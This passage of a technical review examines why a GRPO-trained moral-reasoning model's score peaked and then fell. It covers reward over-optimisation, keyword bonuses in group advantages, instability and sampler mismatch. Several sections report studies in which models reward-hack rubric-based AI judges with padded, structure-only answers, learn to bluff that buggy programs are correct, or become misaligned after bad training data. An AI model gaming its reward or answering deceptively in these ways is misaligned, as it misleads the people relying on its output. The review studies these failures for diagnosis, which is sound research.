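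Incidental features of the data can also distort the timing. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When the answers were similar in length, the model went back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour as the training data changed. An and Du's keyword bonus may have favoured longer reasoning, so it would help to record answer length too.

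Unlike moral-reasoning training, all of these emergent-misalignment experiments use bad training data. A model that learns the task well has learned to do something harmful, and the experiments test how far the harm spreads. An and Du rewarded the same deontological choices that their test measured, so better learning should have raised the test score, and the late decline needs another explanation. The experiments also differ in model size. The 4-billion-weight model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, about the size of An and Du's, showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code.

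### How often the deontological model saw each dilemma

Memorisation through repetition is only possible if the deontological model had seen some dilemmas more than once by step 75. Whether it had depends on the number of dilemmas in each training step:

| | One dilemma per step | Four dilemmas per step |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the 119 dilemmas by step 75 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| First repeated dilemma | step 120 | step 30 |
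| Passes by step 150 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

With one dilemma per step, the model had trained on only 75 of the 119 dilemmas when its score peaked, and it would not repeat any for another 45 steps. Repetition during GRPO therefore could not have caused the score to start falling. With four per step, the model had gone through the data about two and a half times, so repetition could have contributed.

We can't tell from the paper which column applies, because it gives a batch size of 1 but omits the number of devices and the number of batches combined in each step. Even if we knew that An and Du combined four batches on one device, we would still need to know what the batch size counts. The four batches would contain four dilemmas if it counts dilemmas, but one dilemma with its four answers if it counts sampled answers.

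The SFT examples were the first 20% of each framework's training set. If they came from the same 119 dilemmas, the model had already seen about 24 of those dilemmas before GRPO began, each with a deontological, a utilitarian and a virtue answer. It could have memorised some of these answers, though the utilitarian and virtue answers would often have been wrong for the deontological run.

If each step used one dilemma, An and Du's training log already contains a useful test. Each dilemma in the first pass was new to the model, unless it had been used for SFT, so the decision reward on it was effectively a held-out score. Steps 76 to 119 would provide 176 answers to 44 new dilemmas. If the average reward kept rising over those steps while the test score fell, the model was not getting worse at new dilemmas in general. A more likely cause would be a difference between the first 119 dilemmas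 and the last 50, or the way the alignment score compares frameworks. If the reward fell too, the model was getting worse at new dilemmas, and repetition could not be the reason.

Even with four dilemmas per step, a claim of memorisation would still need direct evidence, because GRPO gives the model no fixed answer text to memorise and two and a half passes are not many. Liu and colleagues trained a BERT model for ten passes over its moral examples and reported no late fall in its held-out accuracy.

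Knowing the batch size would not rule out shortcuts or forgetting, because a model can start to favour option A, or lose an ability it had before, in a single pass through the training data. LLaMA's accuracy under the changed card rule peaked well before the end of its first pass, and Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned without seeing any example twice.

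## Over-optimising the reward: theory and experiments

A model can apply everything it learned to new dilemmas and still get worse at them if it learned to earn a reward that only partly measures good decisions. An and Du rewarded their model for matching the answer key and for using words typical of the framework. The first reward is close to what their test measures, so if over-optimisation caused the fall after step 75, the word bonus is the more likely source.

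### Why a reward stops tracking moral judgement

Early in training, an answer that mentions duties and obligations probably also contains reasoning about them, so rewarding the words also rewards the reasoning. As training makes the words more common, more answers contain them without the reasoning, and counting them becomes a less reliable guide to which answer is better.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two ways in which this can happen. In the milder one, the reward equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, answers whose reward is one point above average are better by only

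$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points on average. With equal variances, half of any gain in reward is real. Noise of this kind shrinks the improvement but can't turn it into a decline.

A decline requires the relation between reward and quality to change as the answers change. If longer answers are usually better in the data behind a reward, training pushes the model towards answers longer than any in that data, where extra length stops helping or does harm. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, with problems starting when training raises the bias while quality stays level or falls.

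### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a large reward model standing in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, trained language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. The true reward rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

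where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative when $b$ is positive, so this is a maximum. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the true reward is 1.79. The true reward falls to 1.10 at twice that distance, and the whole gain is lost at $d \approx 12.2$.

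Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which makes the peak higher and further from the starting point. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

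*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

An and Du don't report KL divergence, so nobody can fit the curve to their run, but its shape gives a rough prediction of the decline. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. If $d$ is also proportional to the learning rate, and the rate fell to zero at step 150, the deontological model was only a third further from its start at step 150 than at step 75. At $\tfrac{4}{3}d^*$ the curve keeps 95% of the peak gain. If we apply this to the log-odds of the alignment score, the score would fall from 0.657 to about 0.63, and even with a constant learning rate it would fall only to about 0.47.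 A much steeper decline would suggest a different cause, or a reward that becomes misleading more abruptly than those used to fit the curve.

How far a model can safely move also depends on how much data went into the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

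where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. More data helps slowly: with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by 37%.

In experiments over that range, the best true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. But Aouad and colleagues obtained those rewards by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, not by training one. An and Du's reward is not based on human comparisons, so the formula gives no stopping point for their run.

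### Experiments with rubrics and AI judges

Recent experiments have produced the same rise and fall with rubrics, the kind of reward that Zhang and colleagues used for moral reasoning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model on a separate benchmark.

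On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy. At each step they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so that no single trick would always pay. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in per cent:

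| Model and benchmark | Peak, all criteria | Steps 400–600, all criteria | Steps 400–600, 30% ignored | Steps 400–600, 50% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

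Each peak is the highest of about 30 scores, which slightly exaggerates the declines, and each condition had only one run. But the score fell in all six ordinary runs, and the science declines are far too large to be noise from 368 questions. Ignoring criteria made most of the declines smaller but did not prevent them.

Repeated examples can't explain these peaks. The 600 steps covered the training data about 1.3 times, so a peak at step 240 came roughly halfway through the first pass. Late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late answer from the ordinary 8B run also hit the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain some of that collapse.

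How quickly training over-optimises a reward depends on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or a more accurate open model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. On individual medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

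Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training judge newly credited at each checkpoint. In the medical run with the weaker judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The small judge in Zhang and colleagues' moral-reasoning runs matched GPT-5 on only 69% of theory questions. The tasks differ, but agreement this low makes over-optimisation a real possibility in those runs. No training curve is available for them.

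Training with an accurate judge can still go wrong if the rubric is bad. Judges using the rubric preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one on 86% of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance as a cause but did not test it by changing the rubrics. An and Du's word bonus is an extreme case because it rewards only presence.

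*MetaRubric* (2026) reports another run in which the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. The training judges sometimes gave credit for information that the answer did not contain.

According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward's accuracy in ranking the best answers matters most, more than its average accuracy. For An and Du's reward, the best answers are those with the right decision, and the reward ranks these only by their number of keywords.

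### Experiments with rewards calculated by rules

Rule-based rewards avoid the errors of an AI judge, but training may still improve performance on the easier part of a reward at the expense of the harder part. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps of GRPO, the model earned nearly every length point while its correctness dropped. In a similar run with a larger model, halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers were too long.

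Correctness later recovered, then declined again after about 400 steps. This second decline looks less like over-optimisation. The length reward was already near its maximum and could rise little to offset the lost correctness, so the total reward must have fallen too. The longest answers were also growing again. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages and call it a partial collapse, which makes it closer to instability.

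Rules can also reward a wrong answer directly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a program had a bug. The answer "correct" always earned $b$, because no test can prove a program correct, and "buggy" earned $r$ only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. A model that finds such an input with probability $p$ earns more on average by calling a buggy program correct whenever $b > pr$. In seven sets of experiments, including a logic task and arithmetic problems with a reward for "I don't know", no run that started with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model bluffing on nearly every item.

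Slightly below that threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at the honest task quickly enough. In four runs of the logic task with $pr = 0.95b$, the share of honest verdicts fell early and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. So a fall partway through a run isn't always permanent. An and Du's training stopped at step 150, too soon to rule out a recovery.

An and Du's reward avoids this particular flaw because a right decision always earns a higher reward than a wrong one, however many keywords accompany the wrong one.

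### What the keyword bonus does inside a group

An and Du argue that because the keyword bonus is capped at 2 points, it can't produce answers that sound deontological but give a different verdict. That holds for the total reward, but GRPO's updates depend only on how an answer's reward compares with the others in its group.

An and Du did not make the following calculation. It assumes that they kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation and leaves out answers with no readable decision.

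Suppose each of the four answers picks the aligned action independently with probability $p$. All four make the same decision with probability

$$p^4 + (1-p)^4$$

which is 13% at $p = 0.5$, 66% at $p = 0.9$ and 81% at $p = 0.95$. The share is higher if some dilemmas are easier than others. With $p = 1$ on half of them and $p = 0.8$ on the rest, the average is still 0.9, but 71% of groups agree.

When all four agree, the decision part of the reward is the same for every answer and cancels out. Only the keywords are left to separate them:

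| Group of four answers | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong, no keywords | 3, 3, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All right, with bonuses of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0 | 3.6, 4.2, 4.8, 5.0 | −1.46, −0.37, +0.73, +1.10 |
| One right, three wrong, no keywords | 3, −1, −1, −1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All right, one with four keywords and three with three | 4.2, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

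(These figures divide by the population standard deviation. The sample version, as in the Hugging Face example earlier, makes all of them 13% smaller and leaves the comparison unchanged.)

In the second row, differences in vocabulary produce advantages about as large as those in a group split evenly on the decision. In the last row, a single extra keyword gives an answer the same advantage as being the only one with the right decision. So the cap stops keywords from outweighing the decision in the total reward, but it doesn't limit their influence on the updates when every answer in a group makes the same decision.

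The same thing happens when all four answers are wrong. The one with the most keywords then gets a positive advantage, although the cap was supposed to discourage answers like it.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general result. If every answer has the same main reward and an extra reward $\lambda b_i$, with mean $\lambda\bar b$ and standard deviation $\lambda s_b$, then

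$$A_i = \frac{\lambda b_i - \lambda\bar b}{\lambda s_b} = \frac{b_i-\bar b}{s_b}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight $\lambda$ disappears. Cutting the bonus from 0.3 to 0.03 per word, and the cap in proportion, would therefore have made almost no difference in these groups.

Two other papers describe the same magnification. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend products, an item named by one person in 40 could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation does harm when rewards are noisy and close together, but matters little for right-or-wrong rewards.

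*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, the size of GRPO's update depends on how much the answers in a group disagree. Training on decisions alone would therefore have slowed as the model became consistent. The bonus also keeps the updates going until all four answers reach the cap, which takes seven keywords each.

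### Whether this explains the decline

Nobody has tested whether the keyword bonus caused the deontological score to fall. The calculation shows only that the bonus could have kept changing the model. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so when all four decisions agree, the updates mostly change the wording and have little direct effect on the decision. The wording may still matter, because the model writes its reasoning before it decides. In the wounded-combatant dilemma, duty could mean refusing to kill or protecting one's fellow soldiers, so more duty words could move the decisions in either direction.

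Gwak and Ritter add that large advantages don't always produce large weight changes, because those changes also depend on the gradients, the clip and any KL penalty. In their own experiment, they added a small reward for answers with a certain pattern of uncertainty from word to word. After two passes over 30 competition problems, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 points higher than after training without this reward. One of the benchmarks was those same 30 problems. The training was also short, so it may have ended before any decline.

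The utilitarian run is the strongest evidence against the keyword explanation, because it used the same form of reward and kept improving until step 150. Its final score of 0.964 suggests that its answers agreed with the labels more often than the deontological model's did. If so, groups ranked only by keywords were probably more common in that run, yet its score didn't fall. For the keyword explanation to hold, the deontological keywords would have to be a poorer guide to the right decision than the utilitarian ones.

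The virtue run fits somewhat better. The starting model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so many groups may have agreed from the beginning, leaving mainly the keywords to learn. That run's score fell without rising first.

These measurements would help settle the question:

- **Keyword counts at every checkpoint.** If the bonus was responsible, the counts should keep rising after step 75 on both training and test dilemmas. If nearly every answer already had seven keywords by then, the bonus had stopped driving the updates.
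- **KL divergence at every checkpoint.** In runs with different learning rates, over-optimisation predicts a peak at about the same KL divergence and not at the same step. This can't rule out forgetting, which also tracked KL divergence in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.
- **Decisions after training without the keyword term.** If the score still peaks and falls over several seeds, the decline doesn't need the bonus. If it levels off instead, the bonus probably contributed.
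- **A run with shuffled bonuses.** Gwak and Ritter propose a control of this kind for their own method. Whenever all four answers make the same decision, the developer would hand out their bonuses among them at random. The advantages would stay the same size but would no longer favour particular words, so a decline that persisted would point to noise in the updates.

Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easier reward only when the answer also earns the harder one. Here that would remove the bonus from wrong decisions, but the advantages in a group of four right answers would still depend on keywords. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did, would help more, because the keyword advantages in the second row of the table would then be −0.8, −0.2, +0.4 and +0.6, compared with ±2 for a group split evenly on the decision.

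## Unstable updates in reinforcement learning: theory and experiments

A model can get worse even when its reward is sound and its training dilemmas are representative. Each update relies on a small sample of answers, so part of it is noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a standard inequality to show why this noise matters more as training goes on. If the noise has no systematic direction, one update improves the average reward $J$ by an expected amount of at least

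$$\eta\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla J\|^2-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}V$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla J$ is the gradient (the direction in which the reward rises fastest), $L$ limits how quickly that gradient can change, and $V$ is the variance of the estimated gradient. The first term is progress, which shrinks as the model approaches its best because the gradient gets small. The second is the reward lost to noise, which need not shrink. Halving a small learning rate roughly halves the progress but cuts the loss from noise to a quarter. If the rate stays too high, noise can lower the reward by more than the gradient raises it. The inequality assumes plain gradient steps, so it is only a guide to runs like An and Du's, which used an optimiser that rescales each gradient.

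Updates can go wrong for reasons other than noise. Nearly all the experiments below used mathematics or code, and some of their results apply to two-option dilemmas much better than others.

### Small groups

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. In a small group, one unusually high reward can lift the average above the reward of a fairly good answer, and the update then makes that answer less likely. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, calls this a sign flip. To measure the harm, Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and deliberately reversed the sign of some advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed signs grew, and reversing 5% of them lowered it by about 4%.

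In ordinary runs, accuracy was 78.9% with two answers per problem, 81.3% with four and 84.5% with eight. Larger groups also give the model more examples to learn from, so the runs with reversed signs are better evidence that the signs matter. To reduce sign errors, Kim samples one extra answer and compares rewards with the group's median, which a single outlier barely moves. This raised accuracy with four answers to 84.0%.

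A reward with only two possible values can't produce sign flips, because in any mixed group the right answers are above the average and the wrong ones below it. But An and Du's reward also depended on keywords and on whether the decision was readable, so flips were possible in their groups of four:

| Group of four answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Three wrong decisions and one unreadable answer, no keywords | −1, −1, −1, −3 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
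| Two right and one wrong with seven keywords each, one right with none | 5, 5, 1, 3 | +0.90, +0.90, −1.51, −0.30 |

The update reinforces three wrong decisions in the first group and, in the second, penalises a correct one for its vocabulary. How often either happened depends on how many answers were unreadable and how much their keyword counts varied. Neither figure is public.

Kim's median formula would need changing if the reward depended only on the decision. The formula divides by the rewards' median distance from their median, which is always zero when there are two possible rewards and an odd number of answers.

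### Division by a small standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to lopsided groups, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that this bias favours questions the model has almost settled over those it is still unsure about.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that, for large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, training maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, the probability of a right answer. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain in $p$ raises the objective by 2 times that gain at $p = 0.5$, 3.3 times at $p = 0.9$ and 10 times at $p = 0.99$.

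Groups of four limit this problem because the largest possible advantage in a group of $K$ answers is $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 1.73 for four answers and 3.87 for sixteen. The small groups An and Du used made the advantages noisier but kept them from becoming very large.

Division also leaves another distortion in place, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves. If the reward depends only on the decision, groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing, and the remaining mixed groups are unrepresentative. Training therefore overrates right answers to easy dilemmas and underrates right answers to hard ones. If the model is right 90% of the time on a dilemma, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.1 before division, but in mixed groups of four it averages 0.28. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the advantage should be 0.9 but averages 0.68.

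The simplest fix is to drop the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. This can change what the model learns as well as how steadily it learns. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without the division in their experiments on bluffing. They calculate that, for one of their models, restoring it would have let honest answers win at a lower payoff, so the division isn't always harmful.

*DAPO* (2025) keeps the division but replaces any prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, so that every group in a batch provides a signal. Its developers added five changes to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B. This filter, the last one added, produced the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In An and Du's run, the same filter would have removed the groups in which only keywords separated the answers. DAPO also did best in Zhang and colleagues' comparison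 on moral reasoning, but that result doesn't show which of its changes helped.

### Loss of variety

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. It tends to fall in reinforcement learning because answers that are already likely and earn above-average rewards become even more likely. If entropy falls too far, which researchers call entropy collapse, the model samples nearly identical answers and has little new to learn from.

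In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues relate entropy $H$ to performance $R$ by the formula

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. Performance then has a ceiling of $b - a$, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out. According to a 2025 summary of the paper, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

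Cui and colleagues' fix, KL-Cov, adds a KL penalty on the tokens that lower entropy most, those with both a high probability and a high advantage. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B scored 52.2 with KL-Cov and 45.8 with GRPO, while the 7B model scored 40.6 and 38.6.

Performance can improve without entropy falling, though. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its original level. The model's AIME accuracy kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary GRPO run, which had levelled off. Entropy was also a poor predictor of performance across benchmarks. During training, its rank correlation with the average score ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark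 to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

They also found that less varied training data led to lower entropy, which suggests that training on 119 dilemmas could quickly cause a collapse. But a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000, so a small training set doesn't necessarily hurt performance.

Training on dilemmas with two options is meant to reduce entropy somewhat, because a model that follows deontology consistently should be nearly certain of its decision. Low entropy does harm when the model has settled on the wrong action. If it chooses that action 95% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 81% of groups, and the decision reward can't correct the model in those groups. This could keep a score from rising, but it doesn't explain why An and Du's score fell.

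DAPO's remedy for entropy collapse would probably not have helped An and Du either. It raises the upper limit of the clip from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens can gain probability faster, but the clip has no effect with one update per batch, the default in the software they used.

### Updates that spread to other answers

An update meant to discourage one answer can also make good answers less likely if they share wording or a verdict with it. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can happen between answers to the same dilemma or across different dilemmas.

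Within a group, right and wrong answers may open in the same way, for example by listing the duties involved. The advantages add up to zero, so if the answers are equally long, the rewards and penalties on an identical opening cancel out. But GRPO as first published averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, which gives every token in a short answer more weight. Suppose two right answers have 200 tokens each, two wrong ones have 100, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The net push on a token in the shared opening is

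$$\frac{2}{200}-\frac{2}{100} = -0.01$$

so the opening becomes less likely even though half the answers that used it were right. Both Dr. GRPO and DAPO remove this averaging. In DAPO's sequence of changes, that step raised AIME accuracy by only one point, from 41% to 42%, though its developers report that it also made training more stable.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied the spread between items with two code models on their bug-finding task, in which "correct" always paid and "buggy" paid only with proof. To first order, a step changes the log-odds of the verdict on program $j$ by

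$$\eta\sum_i P_i\,\langle\nabla x_i,\nabla x_j\rangle$$

where $P_i$ is the push from the group of answers about program $i$, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the log-odds of the verdict on each program. The inner product is large when the same change in weights would move both verdicts. In these models, a push towards "buggy" on one program moved the verdict on correct programs almost as much as on other buggy ones.

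When the average reward for answering "buggy" was about three times that for "correct", the share of correct programs that one model called correct fell from 80% to 13% within 40 steps, then recovered to 45% by step 100. The other model's share fell from 74% to 30% and recovered to 52%. Lowering the reward ratio to two fixed the problem, and both models ended close to where they had started or slightly better. Removing the correct programs from training had a much worse effect, and the one model tested this way called every correct program buggy within 30 steps.

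This result applies to moral dilemmas better than most results do because the task has only two verdicts. In at least 132 of An and Du's 171 dilemmas, the deontological choice is action 1, so most early updates would have moved the model towards option A in every dilemma. Once the model reliably chose A in those dilemmas, their decision rewards would have stopped changing it. The remaining dilemmas would have kept moving it towards B, which might have flipped some correct A decisions.

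Displacement could start a late fall, but the fall should partly correct itself, because each flip on a training dilemma makes its group mixed again, and the mixed group then pushes the model back towards A. Displacement therefore fits a dip followed by some recovery better than a long decline.

### Different software for sampling and training

Developers often generate answers with fast sampling software and compute the updates with a different program. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders and computers round the results. With this training-inference mismatch, the updates train a model that differs slightly from the one generating the answers.

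*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports an unusually clean test. Its researchers built a sampler, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used one. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO:

| Sampler | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024 |
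|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, which kept improving | 0.753 | 0.534 |

So a held-out score can rise and then fall in one run but keep improving in another with the same data, reward and training method. GRPO runs with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave a similar result. With one common vLLM set-up, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93, and training was stable with all three seeds.

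The size of the problem depends on the model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability and $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 but 2.55 for one with probability 0.1, so unlikely tokens suffer most. Large values of $\varepsilon$ were much more common in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Rounding can change which weights those are. An and Du's Qwen3-4B-Base always uses all its weights, and in a model of that kind Yu and colleagues found only small differences.

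One fix is to multiply each token's update by $k$, with a cap so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate. In the VeXact experiments, combining a cap with discarding the worst-matched answers gave results close to the exact sampler's.

Lowering the learning rate can also work. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which An and Du also used, on mathematics at a constant rate of $10^{-6}$. Validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, as the mismatch grew. Schedules that began halving the rate at step 125 or 204 prevented the collapse, but one that began at step 250 only delayed it. Average answer length had suddenly tripled around step 110, and Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend using such a jump as an early warning.

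An and Du don't say which software sampled their answers, so it is unclear whether any of this affected the deontological run. If the training software also sampled the answers, the mismatch was probably very small. Length also matters, because Zhang, Li and colleagues' bound on the gradient error grows with the square of an answer's length. Their answers grew to 3,000–4,000 tokens. If An and Du's answers had about 300, the bound would be at least a hundred times smaller, other things being equal.

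### Signs of an unstable run

Scores alone can't separate instability from the other explanations, but the records of a run and repeated seeds can help:

| Evidence | Overfitting | Over-optimisation | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions on training dilemmas | Hold or rise | May fall | Fall |
| Total reward on training dilemmas | Holds or rises | Rises | Falls or swings |
| Right decisions on unseen dilemmas | Fall | Fall | Fall |
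| Gradient norm (the size of the gradient), entropy and KL divergence | Usually change smoothly | Usually change smoothly | May jump |
| Turning point with new seeds | After a similar number of passes | At a similar KL divergence | Varies |

*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a run in which gradient norm, entropy and the mismatch between sampler and trainer all rose together. A single token with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the trainer could be enough to cause trouble. But a run can be unstable even when its records look smooth. In the GRPO run with VeXact's rival sampler that eventually collapsed, the KL divergence between successive versions of the model stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, and the gradient norm jumped later still.

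Runs with different seeds can also diverge late in training. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's settings, two runs looked alike through step 30, yet one ended mostly honest and the other did not. When runs end closer together, their spread gives a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, trained three small models on GSM8K with GRPO, using three seeds each. On a separate test of 50 competition problems, accuracy at the last checkpoint had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 4.3 points between seeds, or roughly one or two problems.

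### How well instability fits the deontological run

An and Du's settings made noisy updates likely. They sampled four answers per dilemma and may have used only one dilemma per update, while Zhang, Li and colleagues used 64 problems with 16 answers each.

The falling learning rate is only weak evidence against instability. At step 75 it was still $2.5\times10^{-6}$, two and a half times the rate at which the same base model collapsed on mathematics, and it didn't drop below that rate until step 120. Summed over the steps, the learning rate reached about $2.8\times10^{-4}$ by step 75, close to the $3.0\times10^{-4}$ at which the mathematics run collapsed. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two runs differed too much in task, batch size and answer length.

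The utilitarian run is stronger evidence against instability, because its score rose until the last step with the same group size, batch size and schedule. Instability could still have affected only the deontological run, either by chance or because its updates were noisier, and with one seed per framework there is no way to tell.

The published reward curve is too noisy to show whether performance also fell on the training dilemmas. Suppose the model was right 80% of the time and each step used four answers to one dilemma. An average over 25 steps would then cover 100 answers. Comparing two such averages could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 11 percentage points if the answers were independent, or 22 if all four answers to a dilemma always agreed. A loss of three to six decisions on the 50 test dilemmas is 6 to 12 points, so a similar loss on the training dilemmas could easily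 go unnoticed in the curve.

If An and Du kept the step-75 checkpoint, they could restart training from it several times with different seeds and score each run on the training dilemmas and a larger set of new ones. If the updates are unstable, some runs should keep improving while others fall, and larger groups or a lower learning rate should reduce the falls. If every run declined on the new dilemmas but held steady on the training ones, overfitting would be the better explanation.

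## Tests of checkpoint selection and early stopping

A developer whose model seems to get worse late in training can keep an earlier checkpoint or stop the run early, even without knowing the cause. With either method, the chosen checkpoint may have scored well only by chance. Stopping early can also end training before the run produces its best checkpoint.

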